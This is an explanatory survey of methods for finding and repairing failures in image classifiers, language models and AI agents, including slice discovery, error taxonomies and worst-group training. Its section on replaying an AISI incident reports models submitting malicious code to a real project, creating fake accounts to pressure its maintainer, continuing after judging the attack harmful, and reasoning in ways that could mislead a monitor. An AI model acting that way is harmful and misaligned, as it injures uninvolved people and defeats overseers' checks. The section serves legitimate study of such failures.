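*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates the collection step for text with a tool called SemSlicer. The user enters a criterion such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question. A large language model can improve the question and answer it for a few sample texts, which then serve as examples. A smaller, cheaper model answers the question for every text in the dataset. This catches texts that a keyword search would miss. When the team looked for hotel reviews about location, searching for the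 word "location" found only 6% of them, and a longer search pattern that the team wrote after reading many of the reviews found 65%.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 known groups in four datasets. Its average F1 score was 71.6% when fully automatic and 75.9% when a person helped write the instructions. Some of its apparent mistakes probably came from gaps in the human labels. The researchers examined 40 texts that SemSlicer had included in a group but the human labels had left out, and judged that 24 of them did belong.

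Classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. The automatic version of SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other group. Labelling 6,000 texts for one criterion took about 15 minutes. It cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators, so a developer can afford to check many hypotheses.

Labelling mistakes still affect the result. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who use CLIP to label images in a similar way, set out how. If p is the share of labelled images that truly belong to the group, then

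observed error rate = p × error rate of the true members + (1 − p) × error rate of the images included by mistake.

Suppose a model fails on 50% of a group and on 5% of everything else. If only 60% of the images labelled as part of the group belong to it, their observed error rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Wrongly included images tend to make a real weakness look smaller, but an algorithm that selects errors has the opposite effect.

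This happened with the women in hats. CLIP applied that description to 7,393 images when only 2,947 fitted, and the classifier's error rate on the group appeared to be 38% instead of 69%. The team then checked 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate how often CLIP was right, and used the result to correct the error rate to 61%. The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, which the team found is not always true. The assumption would fail if, for instance, both networks struggled with hats in dark pictures.

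### Gaps that arise by chance

Even a complete group can mislead if a developer picked it because it had the worst score of many. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) studied this problem using errors made by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into two halves.

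On the first half, JANUS calculates how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels at random and repeats the calculation to show how large a difference can arise by chance. If a property's difference stands out from the shuffled results, JANUS tests the property on the second half, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

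The team first tried JANUS on 160 questions about linked tables, having deliberately made some harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of the harder questions wrong and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed this difference. JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, one of 150 questions that require several steps of reasoning and one of 115 questions about long documents. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned groups with error rates of up to 57% on the first benchmark, where the overall rate was 44%, and up to 93% on the second, where the overall rate was 51%.

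In a separate analysis of the long-document questions, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points on the first half. Only one stood out from the shuffled properties, and its difference fell from 36 points on the first half to 5 on the second.

The model's errors on the public benchmarks could still follow a pattern that JANUS missed. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes and planted one real pattern in each. When the true difference was 10 points, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 4% of the simulations. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time.

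## How are the failures of language models and AI agents diagnosed?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so comparing its answer with the correct label shows whether it failed and which classes it confused. A language model writes free text, which can go wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance. A long answer may contain one bad step among many good ones. An AI agent, a language model that takes actions such as running programs or sending messages, may make a mistake early in a task that causes no visible problem until many steps later.

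Researchers can write new questions to test a language model, whereas slice discovery for classifiers searches existing data. But checking long answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model to identify wrong answers and explain the errors, and any mistakes it makes become part of the diagnosis.

### Sorting wrong answers by the kind of mistake

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) group models' failures by the type of mistake rather than by topic. A model can fail a physics question because it lacks the physics knowledge, multiplies incorrectly or doesn't follow the requested format, and grouping by topic would put all three failures under "physics". ErrorMap is their procedure, and ErrorAtlas is the general list of error types they built with it.

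ErrorMap works as follows:

1. For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then gives the first major error a short label. Later mistakes often follow from the first.
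3. The analyst groups the labels into categories, one batch at a time, and revises the categories as new batches arrive.
4. It assigns every error to one category. Repeating the last two steps within a category produces subcategories.

One problem was to find all positive integer solutions of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001, which are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only one in its final answer. The analyst labelled the error "incomplete solution set", which is more useful to a developer than "algebra".

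ErrorAtlas is based on about 7,000 failures, roughly 10% of the wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 datasets. The datasets cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and software tool use. The language model gpt-oss-120b sorted the failures into 17 categories. The largest was "missing required element", with 15.6% of the failures, followed by misreading the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). Of the 83 models, 82 left out required elements, a type of error on which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little earlier research.

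The categories can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its stated aim. The team found that about 44% of the errors on three benchmarks known for hard reasoning questions had little to do with reasoning. But half of those were computation errors, and some people would count working through a calculation as reasoning.

These percentages are shares of failures, not failure rates. If omissions make up 16% of a model's errors, a developer still doesn't know how often the model leaves something out when a user asks for a complete list. ErrorMap analyses only wrong answers, and its categories describe the answer rather than the input, so it cannot measure a performance gap.

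The shares are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on one group of benchmarks, and ErrorMap linked the improvement mainly to fewer computation errors and fewer incomplete arguments. A customer who doesn't need either improvement might reasonably choose Flash.

### How often the analyst is wrong

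Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the analyst mostly with a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It was given the same material and the proposed analysis, and it accepted 89% of the analyses behind ErrorAtlas. When choosing between the category assigned to an error and another drawn at random, it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This second test is fairly easy because a random alternative such as "unit conversion error" is obviously wrong for most failures, so the result doesn't show that the assigned category was the best of the 17. The two models might also make the same mistakes.

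The results were less favourable when the team reworded the analyst's prompt and read 100 pairs of old and new labels. In 45 pairs, the labels expressed the same idea, with one phrase forming part of the other. In another 30, they differed only in how specific they were. In the remaining 25, the analyst named a different error. Some failures have more than one fair description. For example, a model that writes that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome may lack a fact or may have confused the roles of two molecules. Still, another wording of the prompt might have given a developer a different label for the same failure.

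The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. The procedure recovered 88% of the original categories with a reworded prompt and a 15% sample of the failures. It recovered 52%, including eight of the ten most common, with a smaller analyst model and a 5% sample.

ErrorMap was compared with a human diagnosis only on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Its creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, attributing 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution, which is encouraging, but the two diagnoses could still differ on individual answers.

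The taxonomy's 17 categories covered 95.2% of the failures. However, high coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, because one like "logical reasoning error" could include thousands of mistakes with no common cause.

### Searching for new failures with ProbeLLM

ErrorMap can only sort failures that a benchmark has already exposed. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes new questions, concentrates on the areas where a model keeps failing, and then describes each recurring pattern, called a failure mode.

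ProbeLLM starts with benchmark questions that the model got wrong. A second language model, the generator, uses them to write new questions in two ways. In the broad search, it writes a question on a topic unlike those covered so far. In the local search, it makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a quantity, to see whether the model fails again. The generator can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer.

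Each tested question becomes a point in a tree, with the questions derived from it as branches. To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM gives each branch v below a point u the score

score of v = E(v) ÷ N(v) + β √(ln N(u) ÷ N(v)).

N counts how many new questions a branch has produced, and E counts how many of those the model got wrong. The first term favours branches that have led to many failures, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose β is 1 and u has been extended 20 times. Branch A has produced ten questions, and the model got six wrong. Branch B has produced two, and the model got one wrong. A scores 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, and B scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72. The search extends B next, because two questions are too few to judge it. The same rule chooses between broad and local search.

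After the search, a language model writes a short account of what went wrong in each failure. ProbeLLM embeds this account together with the question, so that failures with similar mistakes are close together even when their topics differ. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of failures and leaves out isolated ones.

A language model describes each group using three typical failures from the group's centre and several from its edge. Each failure from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, which helps keep the description from becoming too broad. In one group, for example, a model had designed a library database with a separate table for authors but also stored the author's name in the table of books, so the two copies could differ.

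Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five starting benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong. ProbeLLM looks for questions that a model will fail, so these figures don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. For four of the models, the team also clustered failures from the original benchmarks:

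| Model tested | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

ProbeLLM's groups are smaller and more numerous. The paper interprets this as a finer diagnosis, which is plausible, but splitting one fault across several groups would have the same effect. Whether two failures count as the same problem also depends, sometimes heavily, on the clustering settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting stayed together under other settings 55% to 82% of the time on average, depending on which of four models was tested.

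ProbeLLM left many failures ungrouped. Among the five models with reported figures, the ungrouped share ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ProbeLLM's coverage is therefore much lower than ErrorAtlas's, partly because its groups are narrower and it doesn't force every failure into one.

### Wrong reference answers

In the main ProbeLLM experiments, a single model, GPT-5.2, wrote the questions, judged the answers and described the errors. Five people with a computer science background checked samples of its work. They agreed with all the sampled verdicts in which it compared an answer with the reference answer. When a failure from another group was added to a group of failures, they identified it with 93% accuracy. They rated the group descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

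The reference answers were a weaker point, since the annotators accepted only about 94% of them. Wrong references matter more as models improve, because they can make up a larger share of the apparent failures. When ProbeLLM tested GPT-5.2 itself, the model failed about 29% of the questions. If 6% of those questions had wrong references and GPT-5.2 lost a mark on each, about a fifth of its apparent failures would be faults in the test. For GPT-3.5, which failed 75% of the questions, the share would be only about a twelfth.

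None of these human checks measures how often a model fails on new questions that fit a description. To measure this, a developer could have the generator write 100 questions from the description alone, without favoring ones the model gets wrong, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar questions outside the group. This would be cheap, since ProbeLLM can produce a question for less than ten cents.

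### Spending a small labelling budget on one suspected slice

Sometimes a developer already suspects what causes a model's error. In an example from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 was asked whether London or Montreal is further north and wrongly answered "Montreal". The model may associate cold cities with the north. A developer could investigate by looking for similar errors, such as GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south.

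Active slice discovery reduces the labelling this search requires. A person first labels a few examples as inside or outside the suspected slice, and a small classifier is trained on these labels. The algorithm then picks another example for the person to label, usually the one whose predicted label is least certain, and retrains the classifier. This repeats until the person reaches a set limit on labels. The final classifier predicts whether any given example belongs to the slice.

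Zhang and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of online comments used to train toxicity detectors. They represented each comment by the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In some experiments they converted these activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The slices were attributes that people had already labelled, so the researchers could check every decision without a judging model.

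Slices defined by identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder, and some barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Readers can disagree with comments on almost any subject, so those comments tend to have fewer words in common than comments about Christians do.

The best result for the "disagree" slice was 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels (about 2%). This figure is optimistic because it is the highest test accuracy the researchers observed across their set-ups, and it required careful tuning. A simpler classifier using the sparse features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Accuracy also depends on how common a slice is. If 80% of comments lay outside it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate.

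The accuracy shows only how well the procedure recognises members of a slice. The developer still has to measure whether the toxicity detector does worse on them, and by how much. Active slice discovery helps with this because it can collect the detector's successes as well as its failures.

### Judging longer pieces of work

All three methods work best on short answers that someone can check. Many tasks that people now give AI models, such as writing a research report, have no single correct answer, and a judging model may miss what an experienced colleague would notice.

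Huang and colleagues restricted ProbeLLM to questions with a definite correct answer because correctness on open-ended tasks is partly subjective, which makes a judging model's verdicts less reliable.

Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output, so they could miss weaknesses they share with the model they are judging.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An agent's log may run to hundreds of steps, and some systems divide the work among several agents. A developer wants to know which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test of whether language models can work this out from the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would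 have turned the failure into a success.

The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two strong reasoning models of the time, were not accurate enough for practical use either. Newer models may do better, but these figures are a reason to check an automatic attribution before changing a system based on it.

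A step is decisive if correcting it would have saved the task. Reading the log cannot confirm this, because the log records only the original run. To test it, a developer has to go back to that step, change it and let the agent continue.

### Replaying one incident under changed conditions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this approach after a serious failure of its own. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world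 harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The attack on the software project was the most severe case. The log of a single run shows that a model can behave in a certain way, but not how reliably or why. One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 mistakenly believed the people it was attacking were characters in the exercise, since it had called them "personas".

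Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, an agent's history can become too long to process, so software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

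They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program generating realistic responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Starting from the same summaries, they separately asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

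The model could draw the right conclusion when asked, which is evidence against a simple factual mistake but does not establish the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to recognise harm when asked directly without teaching it to act on this during long, difficult tasks. Testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Each replay began when the model was already about to submit the code, so the rate measures how often it continued from that point. It doesn't measure the overall risk of an attack, which also depends on how often a new run would get that far. The researchers also put their corrections in a summary, whereas an operator would normally state a task's limits in the initial instructions.

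The researchers ran the same replays on other models and found that the problem was not unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic.

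The team also read the models' written reasoning. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, so a thought missing from the text may still have influenced the model.

When models did argue that the maintainer was simulated, their arguments were often poor. Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's responses than in any other model's. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite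 conclusion, so this pattern fits what the researchers call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

Such reasoning can also mislead a model acting as a judge. Järviniemi and colleagues refer to an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid arguments made its actions look acceptable.

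To test whether the behaviour extended beyond this incident, the team built 100 different simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and an opportunity to attack people unrelated to it. They ran eight recent models and again found that models other than Mythos 5 made such attacks. But models may behave differently when they realise they are in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the incident replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and this awareness generally led models not to attack. Its behaviour in the replays may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do on a real network.

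## Does a diagnosis lead to a repair?

AISI's researchers replayed the attack by Mythos 5 with its supposed cause corrected, and the attacks continued. Repairing a trained model can test a diagnosis in the same way. If a pneumothorax classifier misses untreated patients because it relies on chest drains, removing that reliance should raise its accuracy on those patients. If accuracy stays the same, either the diagnosis is wrong or the repair didn't remove the cause.

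A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct, because extra data or further training can improve a model for unrelated reasons. A fair test needs to compare the repair with one that ignores the diagnosis. Developers also need to check the model's performance on other groups, since a change that helps one group can harm another.

### Collecting images like the failures

The most direct repair is to add training data that resembles the failing inputs. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) chose 160 ImageNet classes on which 20 accurate networks did poorly and collected about 952,000 pictures by searching Flickr for the class names. They then divided images that a standard network had misclassified into 1,031 seed images and 719 held-out images. For each seed image, they used distances between embeddings to select 46 similar pictures from the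 search results for its class. They never used the held-out images to choose data.

| Pictures added to the training set | Number | Accuracy on held-out failures | Accuracy on ImageNet test images, 160 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 62.9% |
| Random pictures from the same classes | 47,426 | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| All the pictures | 952,022 | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Pictures similar to the seed images | 47,426 | 29.6% | 64.6% |

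Random pictures produced about two-thirds of the gain, so only the remaining 9.5 points are evidence that targeting helps. Some of the gain from random pictures may also come from retraining alone. The original network scores zero because the held-out set contains only its mistakes, and any retrained network would probably get some of those images right. Adding all the pictures did more harm than good because many search results were mislabeled.

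Training a model on more data from where it fails can also create a new fault. If a classifier does badly at a second hospital, the obvious repair is to train it on that hospital's X-rays as well. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, for 108 combinations. They scored each model by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of its accuracies on patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this score in 43% of the combinations, and in 51% when they kept the total number of images constant.

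Differences in disease rates explain much of this. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. Networks easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, so in the pooled data the hospital helps to predict the disease. In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose on the groups that this shortcut classifies correctly and fell on the others. Balancing the disease rates removes the correlation, but Compton and colleagues found that it did not always restore performance.

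### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes what training tries to minimise. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss over all the data with the average loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the examples i in g.

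Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one example. A group usually combines a label with a spurious attribute, such as "waterbird on land". Suppose one group makes up 1% of the data and has an average loss of 2.0, while the rest of the data has an average loss of 0.1. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, which is 0.119, whereas Group DRO minimizes the worst group's average, which is 2.0. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example.

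The objective alone may make no difference, because a large network can fit its training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, even if the network has only memorised the rare examples. On a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, ordinary training and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Average accuracy was slightly lower with Group DRO (93.5%) than with ordinary training (95.8%).

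### Refitting the last layer

A biased network may already have learned the features it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

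The repair, Deep Feature Reweighting, discards the network's last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the main tests, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the hair-colour task. Group DRO scored 91.4% and 88.9%, but it needs group labels for the whole training set.

These gains do not confirm that the developer chose the right groups. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced the classes but not the groups. Across four benchmarks, they still averaged 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group balancing. On a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 80.4% without group labels and 81.8% with them. The groups mattered more for hair colour, where it was 73.7% without group labels and 87.0%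 with them.

A better score does not prove that the cause is gone. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer re-training on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations. A developer should therefore repeat the original causal test after the repair, for example by removing the drain from an X-ray and checking whether the output still changes.

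### Suppressing a concept or adding counterfactual images

Concept suppression acts on the direction that represents an unwanted cue inside the network, much like the concept activation vectors of TCAV. One version, P-ClArC, estimates a direction v of length 1 from images of one class with and without the cue. At a chosen layer, it then replaces each image's activations a with

a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where z is the average activation of the images without the cue. If v is (1, 0) and z is (1, 3), activations of (5, 2) become (1, 2). Every image now has the same value along v, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell images apart. But if the network represents drains and collapsed lungs along overlapping directions, suppressing the drain also removes evidence of the disease.

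A second version, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with an added penalty, λ(∇ₐf · v)², where f is the network's output and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is large when a small movement along v would change the output. Both versions need a representative set of images labelled for the cue.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no such labels. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed as well. Suppose a smile detector relies on a watermark, and the generator changes the prediction to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling". Such images add examples to the rare groups in which a cue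 like the watermark disagrees with the label.

The repairs differ most in what the developer must already know or have.

| Repair | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Targeted data collection | A sample of failures and a large pool of roughly labelled images |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example |
| Last-layer refitting | Group labels for a small balanced set |
| Concept suppression | Labels for the cue on a representative set |
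| CFKD | An image generator and a teacher who can label altered images |

### Repairing one cue among several

Group DRO, last-layer refitting and concept suppression correct only for cues the developer has identified. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found on two image collections that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests an extreme case, with four artificial shortcuts planted in small photographs. Of the 16 possible choices of which shortcuts a repair covers, 13 left worst-group accuracy at the floor. The only incomplete choice that did noticeably better omitted just the weakest shortcut, and it still reached only 22.1%. The shortcuts were all easier to learn than the objects, so partial repairs may work better on real data. An audit that examined one attribute at a time could also have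 missed the original fault. When one shortcut disagreed with the label, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or above, because the other three still matched the label.

### Five repairs with scarce data

Many tests of these repairs use validation sets with plenty of examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under harsher conditions, with few images and a strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. They used five image collections:

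- **Squares:** the network must judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the network must recognise smiles, and the cue is how bold a watermark is.
- **Blond:** the network must recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's sex.
- **Camelyon17:** the network must find breast cancer metastases in tissue images, and the cue is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals.
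- **Follicles:** the network must judge the growth stage of ovarian follicles from their layers of cells, and the cue is their size.

The first four collections each had two versions with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label for 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue split one class evenly, while 98% of the other class had the same cue value. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles, a real medical collection of 1,507 images, kept its natural imbalance.

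An uncorrected network reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation set for symmetric Squares. On test data with equal-sized groups, it scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

The table gives average group accuracy on test data, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue. If a cell has two figures, the first was obtained with true group labels and the second with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. A single figure for a repair other than CFKD means the researchers could not get usable labels from SpRAy.

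| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
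| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

With true labels, the three repairs based on explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the other two. CFKD was the most consistent, coming first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It was also the only repair that helped much on Blond. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers inspected the altered tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong.

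The set-up partly explains this ranking. Last-layer refitting works best on data held back from the original training, but here it reused training images, usually eight per group, which the network had often memorised. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already biased. CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data. A human expert could take that role, but would have to judge thousands of altered images, since the researchers generated four for every training and validation image.

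### How group labels limit a repair

SpRAy failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender mostly outlined the clusters by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to the rare group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks belonged there. In other cases the clusters separated images by a different feature, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour of the portraits. Some of these features may also have been shortcuts.

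Across the five datasets with both true labels and SpRAy labels, using SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones reduced the average improvement from 5.9 to 2.0 points for last-layer refitting, from 7.3 to 6.5 for Group DRO, from 13.9 to 10.7 for P-ClArC, and from 15.4 to 12.1 for RR-ClArC. These figures understate the problem because they leave out the datasets where SpRAy failed altogether.

Individual differences in the table are less reliable. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, yet switching to them lowered P-ClArC's score by nine points on the asymmetric version and raised RR-ClArC's by seven on the symmetric one. This is probably because the researchers tried many settings and kept the repaired model with the best average group accuracy on the validation set. When a minority group has only two validation images, the result for one of them changes that average by 12.5 points,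 so a poor model can be chosen by luck.

Wrong group labels make this choice even harder. On symmetric Smiling, one of the RR-ClArC models repaired with SpRAy's labels would have done about as well on the test data as the best model repaired with true labels. The training labels were therefore good enough for an effective repair, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to select a model that scored only 57.0%. On Follicles, the same procedure selected a model worse than the uncorrected one. The quality of the group diagnosis therefore limits these repairs both when the labels guide the correction and when the developer uses them to choose a model.

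Some newer methods try to work without labelled training groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) presents a method that finds the groups itself. On images of skin lesions, it scored slightly higher than Group DRO, which used the training group labels. It also did better than GEORGE on almost every benchmark, but on one it trailed methods that use group labels for validation.

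## What would an account of failures across a whole dataset need to show?

A repair based on a wrong diagnosis can leave a model no better than before, so a developer needs a way to judge the diagnosis itself. A dataset-level account describes which kinds of input fail, how often and why. A sound one should meet six requirements:

1. It gives a membership rule that other people can apply.
2. The model does worse on the complete group that fits the rule.
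3. The result holds on fresh data, after an allowance for the number of groups searched.
4. The account reports what share of the model's failures it covers.
5. The failures share a cause, and an intervention supports it.
6. The account correctly predicts new failures.

In a hypothetical audit, a hospital tests a classifier for collapsed lungs on 10,000 X-rays, and the classifier misreads 600. The auditors suspect that it misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, so they sort the images and count the errors.

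| X-rays | Number | Misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Collapsed lung, drain | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| No collapsed lung | 9,000 | 410 | 4.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

### A rule that others can apply

A second hospital can check for the fault only if it can tell which of its own X-rays belong to the group. The description "collapsed lung without a drain" leaves some cases unclear, such as an X-ray that shows only the tip of a drain. The auditors should write down how to classify these cases and then have two radiologists sort the same 200 images independently. If the radiologists disagree about 30 of them, the 40% error rate depends partly on who did the sorting.

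Automatic sorting needs the same check. When Yang and colleagues had a language model write the sorting instructions for SemSlicer five times, the F1 score for a single group varied by up to 14 points. One researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances, so they changed the criterion. Such changes are sensible, but anyone who rewrites a criterion after seeing the errors should measure the result on new data.

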